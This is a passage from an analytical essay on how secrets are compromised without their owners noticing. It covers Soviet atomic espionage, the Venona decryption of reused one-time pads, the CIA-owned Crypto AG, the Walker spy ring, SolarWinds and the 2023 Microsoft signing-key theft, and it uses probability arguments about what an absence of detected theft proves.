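The Soviets had other sources besides these five. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret papers about the project at the Soviet consulate in New York and walked out. According to OSTI, Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

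### The spies whom investigators did find

Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read mail, but they "caught not one spy at Los Alamos", according to Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy. The first spy there to be identified was Fuchs, in 1949. This conflicts with the National Counterintelligence Center's account, which dates the discovery of the spying at Los Alamos to the late summer of 1945.

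Investigators did better at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. In February 1943 the FBI and Army counterintelligence learned that communists there were passing information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and where possible the Army drafted them and gave them harmless jobs. In 1944 another Berkeley scientist lost his job for meeting Soviet officials.

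The chemist Clarence Hiskey is the best-documented case. The FBI had heard in 1941 that he was a communist, and a former professor told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red". He still got secret work at Columbia University and moved to the Metallurgical Laboratory in October 1943. By then he had been in contact for about two years with Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living illegally in New York (Klehr and Haynes, 2023, *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*).

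In 1944 the Army received a tip about Hiskey, saw him meet Adams, and secretly entered Adams's hotel room, where its agents found notes suggesting knowledge of the project. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him to active duty and sent him to a base in northern Canada. On the way, an investigator searched his luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes. The Army confiscated the luggage without telling him, and Hiskey never reported the loss.

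The Army then passed the Adams case to the FBI, which began watching him in late August 1944, too late to stop most of the losses. Moscow had received a letter from him in June with about 1,000 pages of film and samples of uranium and beryllium, and in August the head of the GRU forwarded another 3,869 pages to the Soviet bomb programme. Some of this material may have come from someone other than Hiskey, because Adams stayed in a Chicago hotel at least eight times before Hiskey moved to the city. In November Adams left an apartment with a heavy suitcase and put it in a car belonging to the Soviet acting consul, who was also the GRU's station chief. Klehr and Haynes believe the suitcase held his last collection of atomic material.

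Neither man was tried for espionage. A trial during the war would have drawn attention to the project and offended an ally. Later, the government could not use the best evidence because agents had obtained it through illegal searches. Adams slipped away from the FBI in January 1946 and reached the Soviet Union.

Investigators may have succeeded in Berkeley and Chicago but failed at Los Alamos because of how the spies handed over their material. In Berkeley and Chicago, scientists dealt with communist organizers or Soviet officers, and investigators could watch those contacts to see whom they met. Fuchs dealt with Gold, an unremarkable chemist whom nobody was following. Wellerstein notes that a courier spares weapons scientists and Soviet officials from having to meet, and counterintelligence officers are likely to watch both groups. Officers who judged the project's security by the spies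 they had caught would have been counting mostly those who took fewer precautions.

### Whether the officers were overconfident

Groves's security staff were less overconfident than the German naval officers who kept concluding that Enigma was secure. The Manhattan Project's leaders assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would eventually learn of it. Security officers thought total secrecy was unlikely in such a large project, and hoped instead to protect the useful details. They investigated about 100 cases of possible espionage, put undercover agents in laboratories and plants, and disguised themselves as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers to follow suspects.

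They also deliberately accepted some risks. Groves recalled that every decision about security, including whom to clear, had to come second to finishing the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". In 1943 the Allies feared that Germany might build a bomb first. Few people understood nuclear physics, and many of them were refugees or had belonged to left-wing groups. A rule excluding all such people would probably have kept out Fuchs, but it would also have kept out Oppenheimer.

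The way the agencies divided the work is harder to defend. The Army, the FBI and naval intelligence shared responsibility for counterespionage in the United States. In April 1943 the FBI agreed not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb project unless military intelligence asked it to. That put one organization in charge of investigating the staff, but it separated those investigations from the FBI's knowledge of American communists and Soviet agents. In Hiskey's case the split also weakened the evidence, because only Army investigators had seen him with Adams. The Army was also divided internally. Late in 1943 the War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to its regional commands, and Groves had to move a specialist unit into the project to keep control of the project's counterintelligence.

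Besides catching Soviet spies, Groves wanted his security staff to keep the project secret from Germany and Japan, and from most of Congress, which might have cut its funding. After the war he told Congress that the system had mainly existed to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to find disloyal people. That explanation helped excuse the failure to catch several spies, but it is consistent with the rules. Need-to-know, censorship and split orders guard against gossip, carelessness and outsiders, but do little to stop a physicist who is discreet at work from passing secrets to a courier on his day off.

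The charge of overconfidence is fairer for the years after 1945, when the race against Germany was over. In 1946 MI5 re-examined its records on atomic scientists who were foreign-born or thought to be on the far left, but still missed Fuchs's spying. In November 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for a visit to the United States based on a British letter, without an FBI check. By then Alan Nunn May, another physicist from the British team, had confessed to spying, so both governments knew that a British clearance could be wrong.

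### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

The false belief that the design was still secret affected American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Groves thought it might take as long as 20 years. The Central Intelligence Agency expected one sooner. On 1 July 1949 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and on 20 September the agency repeated its estimate.

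At least two American policies depended on the same belief. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, an account of how the project had worked. Groves supported publication because he thought the important secrets were technical details, which the report left out. His critics objected that even an outline would save a rival time. Neither side knew that Soviet intelligence already had many of the missing details. Soviet engineers could use the report as a guide to the whole project and the spies' papers to fill in gaps.

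The other policy was an attempt by the United States and Britain to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, in the hope that a rival without it could not make a bomb. A uranium bomb can use a simple design in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another, but it needs a rare form of the metal that is slow and expensive to separate, especially from poor ore. The Soviet Union had enough poor ore to make plutonium in reactors, but plutonium does not work in a gun design and needs implosion instead. The ore policy would therefore have been more effective if implosion had remained secret, but Fuchs and Hall had both described it to the Soviets.

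### How much time the spies saved

The first Soviet bomb had virtually the same design as the one the Americans tested in 1945. OSTI estimates that espionage brought it forward by at least 12 to 18 months. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet programme, thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West, which implies that espionage saved them roughly two or three years.

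Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviets. They did not entirely trust the information they received and redid the work independently. Most of the labour in making a nuclear weapon also goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. Spies supplied some information on those processes, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of the details themselves. Michael Gordin, another historian, suggests that because of all this checking, the stolen information may have reduced uncertainty without saving any time.

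The argument about materials is easier to assess with a formula. Let D be the date when a country has a working design and M the date when it has enough plutonium. It can test a bomb at

T = whichever of D and M is later.

Uranium supplies and industrial capacity may have set the date of the first Soviet test in 1949, as the sceptics say, but espionage may still have saved time, because without it the design might have delayed the bomb. Assuming the plutonium was not going to be ready before the summer of 1949, stealing the design saved no time if Soviet physicists would have finished their own in 1948, and about two years if they would have finished it in 1951.

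Design information could also have changed M. A government that doubted whether implosion would work might have put much more of its scarce ore and labour into separating uranium and waited longer for either material. Stolen reports on the production plants, including the thousands of pages that Adams sent, may also have helped directly. Checking a design is also usually quicker than inventing one, so Gordin's lower limit of zero seems unlikely, though historians cannot rule it out. A saving of one to three years fits the evidence best.

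The time saved by espionage also helps explain why the forecasts were wrong. The Central Intelligence Agency's most probable date was nearly four years too late. Espionage accounts for about a third of that error by OSTI's estimate and perhaps most of it by Holloway's, so analysts who had known about Fuchs might have come fairly close. Groves's forecast of 20 years would have been wrong by more than a decade even without espionage. His larger mistake was to underestimate Soviet science and industry, and catching the spies could not have corrected that.

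## Unchecked trust in suppliers, key procedures and cleared staff

The Soviet officers who ran the atomic spies reported to Moscow in a cipher that no enemy could break, provided nobody used the same page of key twice. They had better reason to trust it than the Germans had to trust Enigma, because a mathematical proof supported it. But the proof didn't cover the printing of the key, and in 1942 the Soviet printers issued thousands of pages twice. Other owners of secrets have relied just as heavily on a manufacturer, a custodian or a software company that nobody had checked.

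### Why a one-time pad is unbreakable, and how reuse breaks it

A Soviet code clerk disguised a telegram in two steps, much as British clerks did with Naval Cipher No. 3. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a joint history by the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), describes a codebook that gave each word or phrase a four-digit number. The clerk then added random digits from a printed pad to these numbers, one digit at a time without carrying, so that 8 plus 4 gave 2. The receiver subtracted the same digits using a copy of the pad.

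Suppose a codebook contains only four words, and the next digits on the pad are 6472. The clerk wants to send "agent", which is 3815 in the codebook, and the sum is 9287. An enemy who has stolen the codebook still cannot read the message, because every word in it would give 9287 with some key:

| Word | Code number | Key that would give 9287 |
|---|---|---|
| agent | 3815 | 6472 |
| ship | 2094 | 7293 |
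| tractor | 5520 | 4767 |
| Tuesday | 7163 | 2124 |

The pad's digits are random, so all four keys are equally likely, and the enemy knows no more about the word than before intercepting the message. A faster machine would not help, because no test can distinguish the right key from the wrong ones.

Suppose another clerk uses the same page to send "ship". Adding 6472 to 2094 gives 8466. The enemy subtracts this from the earlier group, 9287, digit by digit, and gets 1821. Both groups contain the same key, so the subtraction removes it and leaves the difference between the two code numbers. Of the 12 possible differences between two words in this codebook, only "agent" minus "ship" gives 1821. The enemy now has both words and can work out the key from either.

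American analysts had a much harder job because they had no Soviet codebook, and in a book with thousands of entries, the code numbers for many pairs of words differ by the same amount. Hatch notes in *Venona* (2022) that even when the Soviets had used a one-time pad page twice, the analysts could not be sure of recovering the messages.

### How the Americans read the Soviet telegrams

For a few months in early 1942, the cryptographic centre of the Soviet intelligence service later called the KGB printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of key. Historians do not know why, though the German advance on Moscow had put the whole Soviet state under strain. The centre bound the copies into different pads, often with different page numbers. The pads went to different users, so a clerk in New York who followed every rule could not have noticed the duplication.

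It would have been easy to check for duplicates at the printing works. If a stock of 70,000 pages consisted of 35,000 matching pairs, an inspector could take 1,000 pages at random, sort them by their opening digits, and expect to find about seven pairs. Whoever ordered the duplicates presumably knew about them already, but the officers who trusted the pads evidently did not.

According to a declassified history from the U.S. Department of Defense, the Americans also believed the Soviet system was unbreakable and made no serious attempt on it until 1 February 1943, though they had been collecting Soviet telegrams since 1939. By then they had learned from decrypted Japanese messages that Finnish codebreakers were making progress with Soviet ciphers. Gene Grabeel, who had recently been a schoolteacher, began sorting the telegrams at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia.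 The project later became known as Venona.

That autumn Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs of repeated key in telegrams about trade. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and his colleagues discovered that the pads used for trade messages shared pages with another system, which turned out to be the KGB's. Removing the key still left the messages in code. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed the codebook by studying how its numbers were used, and late in 1946 he solved the part that clerks used to spell out English names. On 20 December he read a message from 1944 that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project.

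Codebreaking success depended on how many duplicate pages the Soviets had used. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), analysts could read 49% of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. They translated about 3,000 messages in all.

Most of the people in the messages appeared under codenames, so the FBI had to match the codenames to real people. According to a January 1945 message, an agent called SIMA was moving to the Justice Department's headquarters in Washington. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, thought the date of the move proved that SIMA was Judith Coplon, a young analyst there. The FBI routed documents through her office as bait and arrested her in March 1949 with some of them in her purse. Venona also exposed Klaus Fuchs and other atomic spies.

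### What Moscow learned about Venona

Moscow had heard of threats to its ciphers long before Gardner read any of its messages. Before the end of 1941, a Soviet agent in Berlin reported that the Germans had obtained a Soviet codebook from the Finns and were trying to exploit it. Moscow did not replace the compromised KGB codebook until late 1943. Benson and Warner explain that losing a codebook was not alarming in itself, because the pads were supposed to protect messages even from an enemy who had it. That reasoning was correct as long as the pads themselves were secure.

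In 1944 Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, reported that British codebreakers had started working on Soviet ciphers. Around the same time Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were close to breaking a Soviet code. On 1 May 1944 KGB clerks began using a new way to show the receiver where in the pad to start. Benson and Warner suspect the change was cosmetic, meant to satisfy worried superiors. It left the pad's page numbers undisguised, which made duplicate pages easier to find.

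The Soviets also had an agent at Arlington Hall, William Weisband. A fluent Russian speaker, he joined its Russian section in 1945 and watched Gardner extract the scientists' names. He could have told Moscow by 1947 that the Americans were reading KGB messages. From autumn 1949 Philby, by then the British liaison officer in Washington, regularly received the translations. Moscow was therefore unaware of the break for between one and three years after Gardner's first results in 1946, far less time than the Germans were unaware that Enigma had been broken.

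The Soviets learned this too late to protect the messages, because they had already used nearly all the duplicate pages and could not take back telegrams that the Americans had copied. But in October 1949 they began warning their American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico.

Arlington Hall trusted Weisband much as Moscow trusted its pads. According to the NSA, he had reportedly been a Soviet agent since 1934, eight years before he joined the army's codebreakers. The FBI learned of him in April 1950 from Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker who said that Weisband had once been his Soviet handler. York's codename was in the Venona messages, so the decrypts helped to uncover the man who had betrayed the project to Moscow. Weisband always denied spying, and the government never prosecuted him for it. It kept Venona secret from the American public until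 1995, more than 45 years after Moscow had learned of it.

### Crypto AG

A government that cannot design a strong cipher machine has to buy one. More than 120 countries bought theirs from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, and assumed the company meant them to be secure. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of the company from 12 June 1970. The CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994.

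The two governments paid $5.75 million for the business. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, quotes the Washington Post's finding that the Americans then controlled nearly every aspect of it, including whom it hired, how it weakened its algorithms and which countries it sold to. Its customers were paying for products that exposed them to spying. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century — V*, which reprints part of the Post's investigation.

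A buyer can easily check that a cipher machine works by enciphering a message on one machine and deciphering it on another, but a rigged machine also passes this test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine has 10²⁰ settings but its designers have arranged for them to produce only a billion different streams of key. An attacker who knows this and tries a million streams a second needs at most about 17 minutes, while one who assumes that every setting produces a different stream expects to need about three million years. To find the fault, the buyer has to analyse the design as an enemy would, and a government that needs to buy its machines may not have staff who can do that.

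The Americans read Egyptian messages during the Camp David peace talks of 1978, Iranian messages during the hostage crisis of 1979, and more than 19,000 messages from the Iran-Iraq War. They passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982.

Some customers became suspicious. Syria complained about its machines, and Crypto sent an engineer, Peter Frutiger, to Damascus several times. Frutiger had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. According to The News International, he apparently fixed the machines' weaknesses without asking headquarters. In 1977 the NSA complained that Syrian diplomatic messages had suddenly become unreadable, and Crypto's chief executive, who knew about the CIA's role, dismissed Frutiger. The eavesdroppers noticed at once when Syria's security improved, but Syria had no comparable way to tell when its security was poor.

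Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War. A mathematician sent to Buenos Aires by Crypto blamed an outdated voice scrambler and said that the main cipher machine was still unbreakable. The Argentines kept buying from the company, even though its assessment of its own machines could not be independent.

Proof came in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase, when the Washington Post and the broadcaster ZDF reported on a classified CIA history of the operation that they had obtained. Greg Miller wrote the newspaper's account, *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020). Schneier, in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), objected that "This isn't really news", because specialists had long known that the company rigged its machines for the Americans. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Customers who did evidently didn't think rumours justified replacing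 an entire communications system, and many had no obvious alternative supplier.

### John Walker's key lists

Navies expect to lose cipher machines to an enemy now and then, so they design the machines to stay secure as long as the enemy lacks the current key. The US Navy entrusted its key lists to custodians with special clearances, including John Walker, a communications specialist.

In late 1967 Walker went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell Navy secrets. In early January 1968, according to the history website Station HYPO, he left keys for the KW-7, a cipher machine for teleprinters, at a hiding place in the Virginia countryside. Later that month North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship with cipher machines on board. An enemy who has both the machine and the key can read messages without any codebreaking.

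Changing the key regularly limits the harm when an enemy captures one list. It did not help here, because the people selling the lists also handled each new one. An inventory would not have helped much either, since a custodian can copy a list and put it back in the safe.

Walker sold material from at least 1967 until he retired from the Navy in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. He had also recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist with access to cipher material, and later his brother Arthur and son Michael. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* (2024) estimates that he earned $1 million. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that Walker and Whitworth did the most damage because they had access to key material, messages to and from missile submarines, and reports on how American submarines tracked Soviet vessels.

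Sources date the end of the compromise differently. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers* dates the Soviet ability to decipher American naval messages from 1967 to 1983, while Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger spoke of 18 years of losses, which extends the spying to the arrests in 1985.

USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that Walker's Soviet handlers had warned him about his wife, Barbara. In November 1984, long after the marriage had broken down, she telephoned the FBI's Boston office and described his spying, according to the website FBI Studies (2015). The FBI did not open a full investigation until 12 March 1985. ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022) reports that agents interviewed her and her daughter again, gave both polygraph tests and concluded that the spying was real. They arrested Walker on 20 May, after he had left a package of classified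 material for the Soviets to collect.

Barbara Walker had known about the spying for years, so the FBI could have learned of it much earlier if she had spoken or if somebody had asked her. By the time she called, the Navy's codes had been open to the Soviets for at least 16 years, and they might have stayed open if she had kept quiet.

### SolarWinds

Companies and agencies are told to install software updates quickly because updates close security holes. Their computers can check an update's digital signature to confirm that it comes from the manufacturer, but the signature does not show whether somebody altered the software before the manufacturer signed it.

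SolarWinds, a Texas company, made Orion, which many organizations used to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US government's audit office, attributes the attack on the company to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* cites SolarWinds' chief executive as saying that the intruders were in the company's network as early as January 2019. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, summarizing findings by New York's financial regulator, reports that they first gained access to Orion itself around September 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code, and added a hidden backdoor, later called Sunburst, on 20 February 2020. SolarWinds then sent corrupted updates to its 18,000 Orion customers between March and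 June.

Unusually, organizations that delayed their updates that spring were safer than those that installed them promptly. The backdoor was also in a program that had wide access to networks because administrators used it to monitor them for problems.

The intruders seem to have used only a small part of the access they had gained. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) reports that they entered the networks of nine federal agencies. They had good reason to be selective, because each network they entered raised their risk of discovery. If each victim had an independent 1% chance of noticing them, they would have had a 63% chance of being discovered after entering 100 networks, and would almost certainly have been discovered after entering all 18,000.

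One of their victims was FireEye, a company that investigates computer break-ins. On 8 December 2020 it announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. While investigating that theft, its researchers found the backdoor in Orion, and on 12 December they told SolarWinds. The next day, the US government ordered federal agencies to act. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for nearly two years, and customers had been installing the backdoor for about nine months.

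FireEye found the backdoor in Orion while investigating a theft from its own systems, not through a planned inspection of the software. It had the skill and the motive to trace how the intruders got in. If they had left FireEye alone, they might have gone on spying on government networks for much longer.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

When someone signs in to an online mail service, the service gives their computer a digital token so that they don't have to sign in again for every request. The service signs each token with a secret key, and the mail servers check the signature. Anyone who has the key can make a valid token for any account it covers, without knowing the password.

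In May and June 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft key to read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, links the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

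Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and when this caused a large outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them at all. It had no alarm to alert staff to old keys that were still valid. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, not those of businesses and governments. But Microsoft had started listing both kinds of key in one place and had not properly updated the software meant to distinguish them. Government mail servers therefore accepted passes that the intruders had signed with a consumer key.

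The State Department's security staff discovered the intrusion. They paid for a premium licence that included a log of every time a program opened a mailbox. They knew which programs normally read the department's mail and how, and had written a rule, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", to alert them to unusual entries in the log. They first saw something odd on 15 June 2023, and the rule produced several alerts the next day, a Friday. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

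Microsoft's systems had not raised an alarm because the forged tokens carried a valid signature. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected them by checking whether they matched the way its system produced tokens. Even after the State Department's call, Microsoft assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. Microsoft did not realize until 26 June that somebody else was signing tokens with its key.

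Most of the other victims could not have found the intrusion themselves. American government analysts recreated the intruders' method of reading mail and judged that it always left entries in the mailbox log, but few if any other victims had paid for access to that log. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that intruders had been in the department's mail, and logs later showed that they had first got in on 6 June. The department asked for the detailed mailbox records from before it had the premium licence, but Microsoft had never collected them.

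Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May. The Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because companies usually keep such logs for only 30 days, and 15 May was about a month before the State Department's call. The intruders set up their first known servers for the operation at about that time, which gives the date some independent support.

### Microsoft's changing account of the theft

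Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had obtained the key, including that an insider had stolen it when Microsoft created it and that a quantum computer had broken the encryption.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a software fault had let the key end up in the crash dump, a file recording the contents of the computer's memory. Staff then moved the file from the isolated signing network to the ordinary corporate network to study the crash. Storm-0558 had broken into an engineer's account that year and could have reached the file there. Microsoft had no logs showing that the intruders copied it, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

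Soon afterwards Microsoft realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the published account. It had told the Board early in the review that the errors were "not material". After repeated questions, it added a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after publication and eight days before the date on the Board's report. Microsoft kept its broader explanation that an operational error had let the key leave the secure network and that the intruders had reached it through the engineer's account. The Board found no evidence for that either, and concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

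The September account resembled the German navy's report of October 1941. Its steps were all possible and together explained the loss, but nobody had shown that they had happened. A plausible explanation can do harm even if the owner has admitted the theft. The Board argued that losing a key by unknown means is far more serious than losing it by known ones, because the owner cannot tell whether the weakness still exists. Customers who believed the September account had reason to think the weakness had been fixed.

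The engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought a smaller company in 2020, and Microsoft believes his laptop was already compromised. Microsoft gave him access to its corporate network without detecting any compromise, and Storm-0558 was inside that network between April and August 2021. If the intruders stole the key then, Microsoft didn't notice for about two years, but if they stole it some other way, the delay could have been anything from a few weeks to seven years.

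### How the five compromises came to light

Moscow, Crypto's customers and the US Navy all learned of the compromises from people who already knew about them. Moscow had agents among the codebreakers, somebody let journalists see the CIA's history of Crypto, and Barbara Walker called the FBI. Routine controls seem to have played no part in these discoveries. They mostly checked whether people followed the procedure, and in each case the procedure looked normal. As far as Soviet clerks could tell, they used every page of their pads only once. Crypto's machines enciphered and deciphered correctly, and John Walker's clearance was valid.

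SolarWinds and Microsoft learned of their intrusions from customers. Of these defenders, only the State Department clearly caught the adversary through regular monitoring. Microsoft's servers accepted the forged passes because their signatures were valid. The department's rule worked because it flagged unusual activity in its mail, whether or not the pass was valid. This required a paid log, three years of experience with unusual access to mailboxes, and staff willing to follow up another alert from a rule that had been wrong before.

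These cases probably make routine controls look worse than they are, because historians and official inquiries concentrate on compromises that lasted a long time or did great damage. A break-in that an alarm stops on the first day rarely gets a book or a public report.

But intruders can also make an alarm less likely to go off. With its stolen key, Storm-0558 could have opened almost any Exchange Online mailbox worldwide, but it chose a few hundred. Microsoft thinks the group was weighing what it could learn against the risk of being noticed. If the group had opened fewer mailboxes, or had avoided the State Department, Microsoft might not have discovered that summer that its key had been stolen.

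## What the absence of a detected theft proves

When the owner of a secret says nobody has stolen it, this usually means nobody has noticed a theft. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the owner was to notice one.

### How much silence is worth

Let p be the probability that a secret is compromised, as estimated before anyone looks for signs of a theft. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the owner would have noticed a compromise by now. Suppose for the moment that there are no false alarms. An owner can then hear nothing for either of two reasons. The secret may be safe, which has probability 1 − p, or it may be compromised without anyone having noticed, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − pd, so the probability of compromise after silence is

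p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 300 of 1,000 owners have had their secrets stolen, p = 0.3. If d is 0.2, 60 of the 300 detect the theft and 240 do not. Those 240 and the 700 owners whose secrets are safe make 940 who have detected nothing, and about 26% of them have had their secrets stolen. If d is 0.9, only 30 thefts go undetected, and the share falls to about 4%. Owners in both cases can truthfully say that they have no evidence of a theft, but this lowers their risk from 30% to 4% when detection is good and only to 26% when it is poor.

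The detection probability has to include the chance that investigators believe the evidence. Suppose a compromise has a 90% chance of producing visible signs, but investigators have only a 10% chance of accepting them. Then d is 0.09, and finding no theft lowers a 30% risk of compromise only to 28%. The German navy had this problem because its investigators repeatedly explained away signs of compromise.

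A long silence may prove no more than a short one if the detector is broken. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone et al., 2014) describes how ships listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. Searchers did not find the wreckage until 3 April 2011. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) points out that the ships had apparently listened in the right area, but the beacons had failed. Searchers who had ruled out that area because of the silence would not have found the aircraft.

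Stone's team had given the French investigators two maps of where the wreck might be, one assuming the beacons had worked and one assuming they had failed. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) concedes that a single calculation covering both possibilities would have been better.

The same approach works for a secret. Suppose there is a 30% risk that an intruder already has access, and an even chance that the owner's monitoring can detect this intruder. If it can, it has a 90% chance of doing so each year. Otherwise it never will. The average is 45% a year, and an owner who applied that average afresh each year would conclude that five quiet years had cut the risk to about 2%. The correct figure is about 18%, and it would stay there after 50 quiet years. Working monitoring would almost certainly have exposed the intruder in the first year or two, so later quiet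 years add almost no evidence.

### Adding up ambiguous signs

Most owners of a secret eventually see signs that it may be compromised, but the signs are usually ambiguous. A convoy that turns away from a patrol line may have been warned by a decrypted message, or it may have been lucky. The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely the sign is if the secret is compromised than if it is safe.

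A 5% chance of compromise means odds of 1 to 19. A sign that is twice as likely with a compromise as without one doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Four such signs, if they are independent of one another, multiply the original odds by 16, giving 16 to 19, or about 46%.

An investigator who returns to a 5% estimate of compromise before examining each new sign will never get above 10%, even after a hundred signs. The innocent explanation is more probable each time, but the investigator mistakenly treats it as settled and forgets that the sign made compromise somewhat more likely.

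The German naval inquiry of October 1941 made this mistake with its four cases. The figures of 5% and two are invented, but an investigator who accepted them and combined the evidence from all four cases would have told Dönitz there was a nearly even chance that his cipher was broken.

That result assumes the signs were independent, but they were not fully independent. According to the Naval Submarine League, the investigators used direction-finding to help explain both the British message of 6 September and the shipping directive of 17 September. If British direction-finding was good enough to produce one of these, it could probably have produced the other, so the second sign adds less than the first. If it adds nothing, the odds rise by a factor of eight instead of 16, and the probability is 30%. If a single innocent cause explained all four signs, they would count as one, and the probability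 would again be 9.5%.

The four cases also differed in strength as evidence. The captured equipment was a reason to think the British could have broken the cipher, but it didn't show what they knew, so it belongs in the estimate of p. The submarine at the Cape Verde rendezvous was much stronger evidence, because little besides a decrypt or a traitor would have sent it to that bay on that day. If its arrival was ten times as likely under compromise, and the two signs that direction-finding could explain count as one, then the other three cases raise the odds of compromise by a factor of 20, to a probability of about 51%.

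In the investigators' defence, they had picked out these incidents because they looked suspicious. A fair count would also include times when the British seemed to know nothing, such as that September, when U-boats sank many ships in a convoy off Greenland. If such a loss was half as likely with the cipher broken as with it secure, it offsets one of the weaker signs of a break.

However, the navy did not need to be convinced that its cipher was broken to justify replacing it. Replacing a cipher makes sense if the probability of compromise multiplied by the harm a new cipher would prevent is greater than the cost of the change. Even at a 9.5% probability, the change is worthwhile if that harm is more than about 11 times the cost.

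### Why dwell times do not reveal the detection probability

An owner who wants to estimate d might start with published dwell times, such as the medians of 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

The overall median partly reflects how soon extortionists contact their victims to demand payment. In 14% of all the cases Mandiant investigated, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Spies have no reason to make such contact, since they want the victim never to find out.

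The median for espionage covers only spies who were caught, so it is almost no help in estimating d. Suppose spies break into 1,000 companies. Whether the companies catch 900 of the spies or only 100, the median time to detection among those caught could be 122 days, but d would be 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Better detection can make dwell times look worse. Suppose a company has caught one clumsy intruder, after ten days. Better monitoring then reveals two others who have been inside for 400 days. The company's median dwell time rises from ten days to 400, though its security has improved. The overall median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but Mandiant attributes this largely to the number of cases it handled involving spies or North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at companies under false identities, so the rise does not show that defenders became slower.

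The company can at least use its records to set an upper limit on d. If it keeps logs for 90 days and searches them thoroughly once a year, it can find traces of a one-day visit only if the visit fell in the 90 days before the search. So d is at most about 25% for such visits, however good the analysts are. It would be lower for a visitor who also wiped the logs. Kutscher adds that network devices have little storage, so an investigator who examines one may find few traces even if an intruder is using it.

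### Measuring detection with planted thefts

A more direct way to estimate d is to stage thefts. The owner has a trusted outsider copy a marked file without warning the staff who watch the network, then records whether they notice and how long they take. Mandiant similarly advises companies to use red teams, specialists who imitate attackers, and to time how long the defenders take to respond. It also advises them to check that important systems are producing the logs they are assumed to produce, which is an easy way to discover a dead beacon.

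A few successful tests are weak evidence that the detection rate, d, is high. If the staff notice ten planted thefts out of ten, d could still be as low as 0.74, because at that value they would notice all ten about one time in 20. If d is 0.74, detecting no theft lowers a 30% risk of compromise only to about 10%. To be similarly confident that d is above 0.9, the owner would need the staff to notice 29 planted thefts in a row.

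Planted thefts also test only the methods that the testers think of. Detecting 29 out of 29 thefts that use ordinary hackers' methods may be weak evidence that owners would detect a foreign intelligence service with a forged key. So owners should treat the measured detection rate as an upper limit unless their testers are as skilled as the adversary.

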